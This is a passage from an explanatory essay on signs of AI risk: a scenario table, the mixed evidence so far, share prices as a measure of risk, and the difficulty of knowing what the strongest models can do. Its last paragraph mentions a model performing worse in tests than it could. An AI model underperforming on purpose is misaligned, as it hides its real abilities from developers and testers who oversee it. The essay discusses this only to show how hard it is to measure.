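| Use of the best systems | companies sell them soon after training | companies or governments keep them for themselves |
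| Time from invention to wide use | months | years |
| Automation of AI research | it keeps pace with other work | it is nearly complete while other work still needs people |
| Failures | there are many small ones that people can learn from | the first serious one can't be undone |

The evidence so far is mixed. AI is cheap compared with people on the tasks it can do, and companies sell access to most of their leading models, which points towards growth coming first. Slow adoption points the other way, as does the automation of AI research, which seems to be moving faster than that of most other work. People can learn from limited failures like the Hugging Face attack, if they change what they do as a result.

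Share prices might react sooner than GDP, since investors try to anticipate profits. Kokotajlo agrees that the value of AI companies is a better measure than world output, though still not a great one. Share prices would be a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because no investor can collect on a bet that everyone will die. A high share price could mean that investors expect AI to be safe, or only that they expect it to be profitable for as long as people survive.

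All of these signs depend on knowing what the most capable systems can do. If a company keeps its best model secret, outsiders can't compare the model's abilities with its effect on the economy. If a model performs worse in tests than it could, even its developers can't make that comparison. Independent testers with access to unreleased models could help with the first problem. To help with the second, they would need ways to detect when a model is underperforming, which is much harder than measuring GDP.
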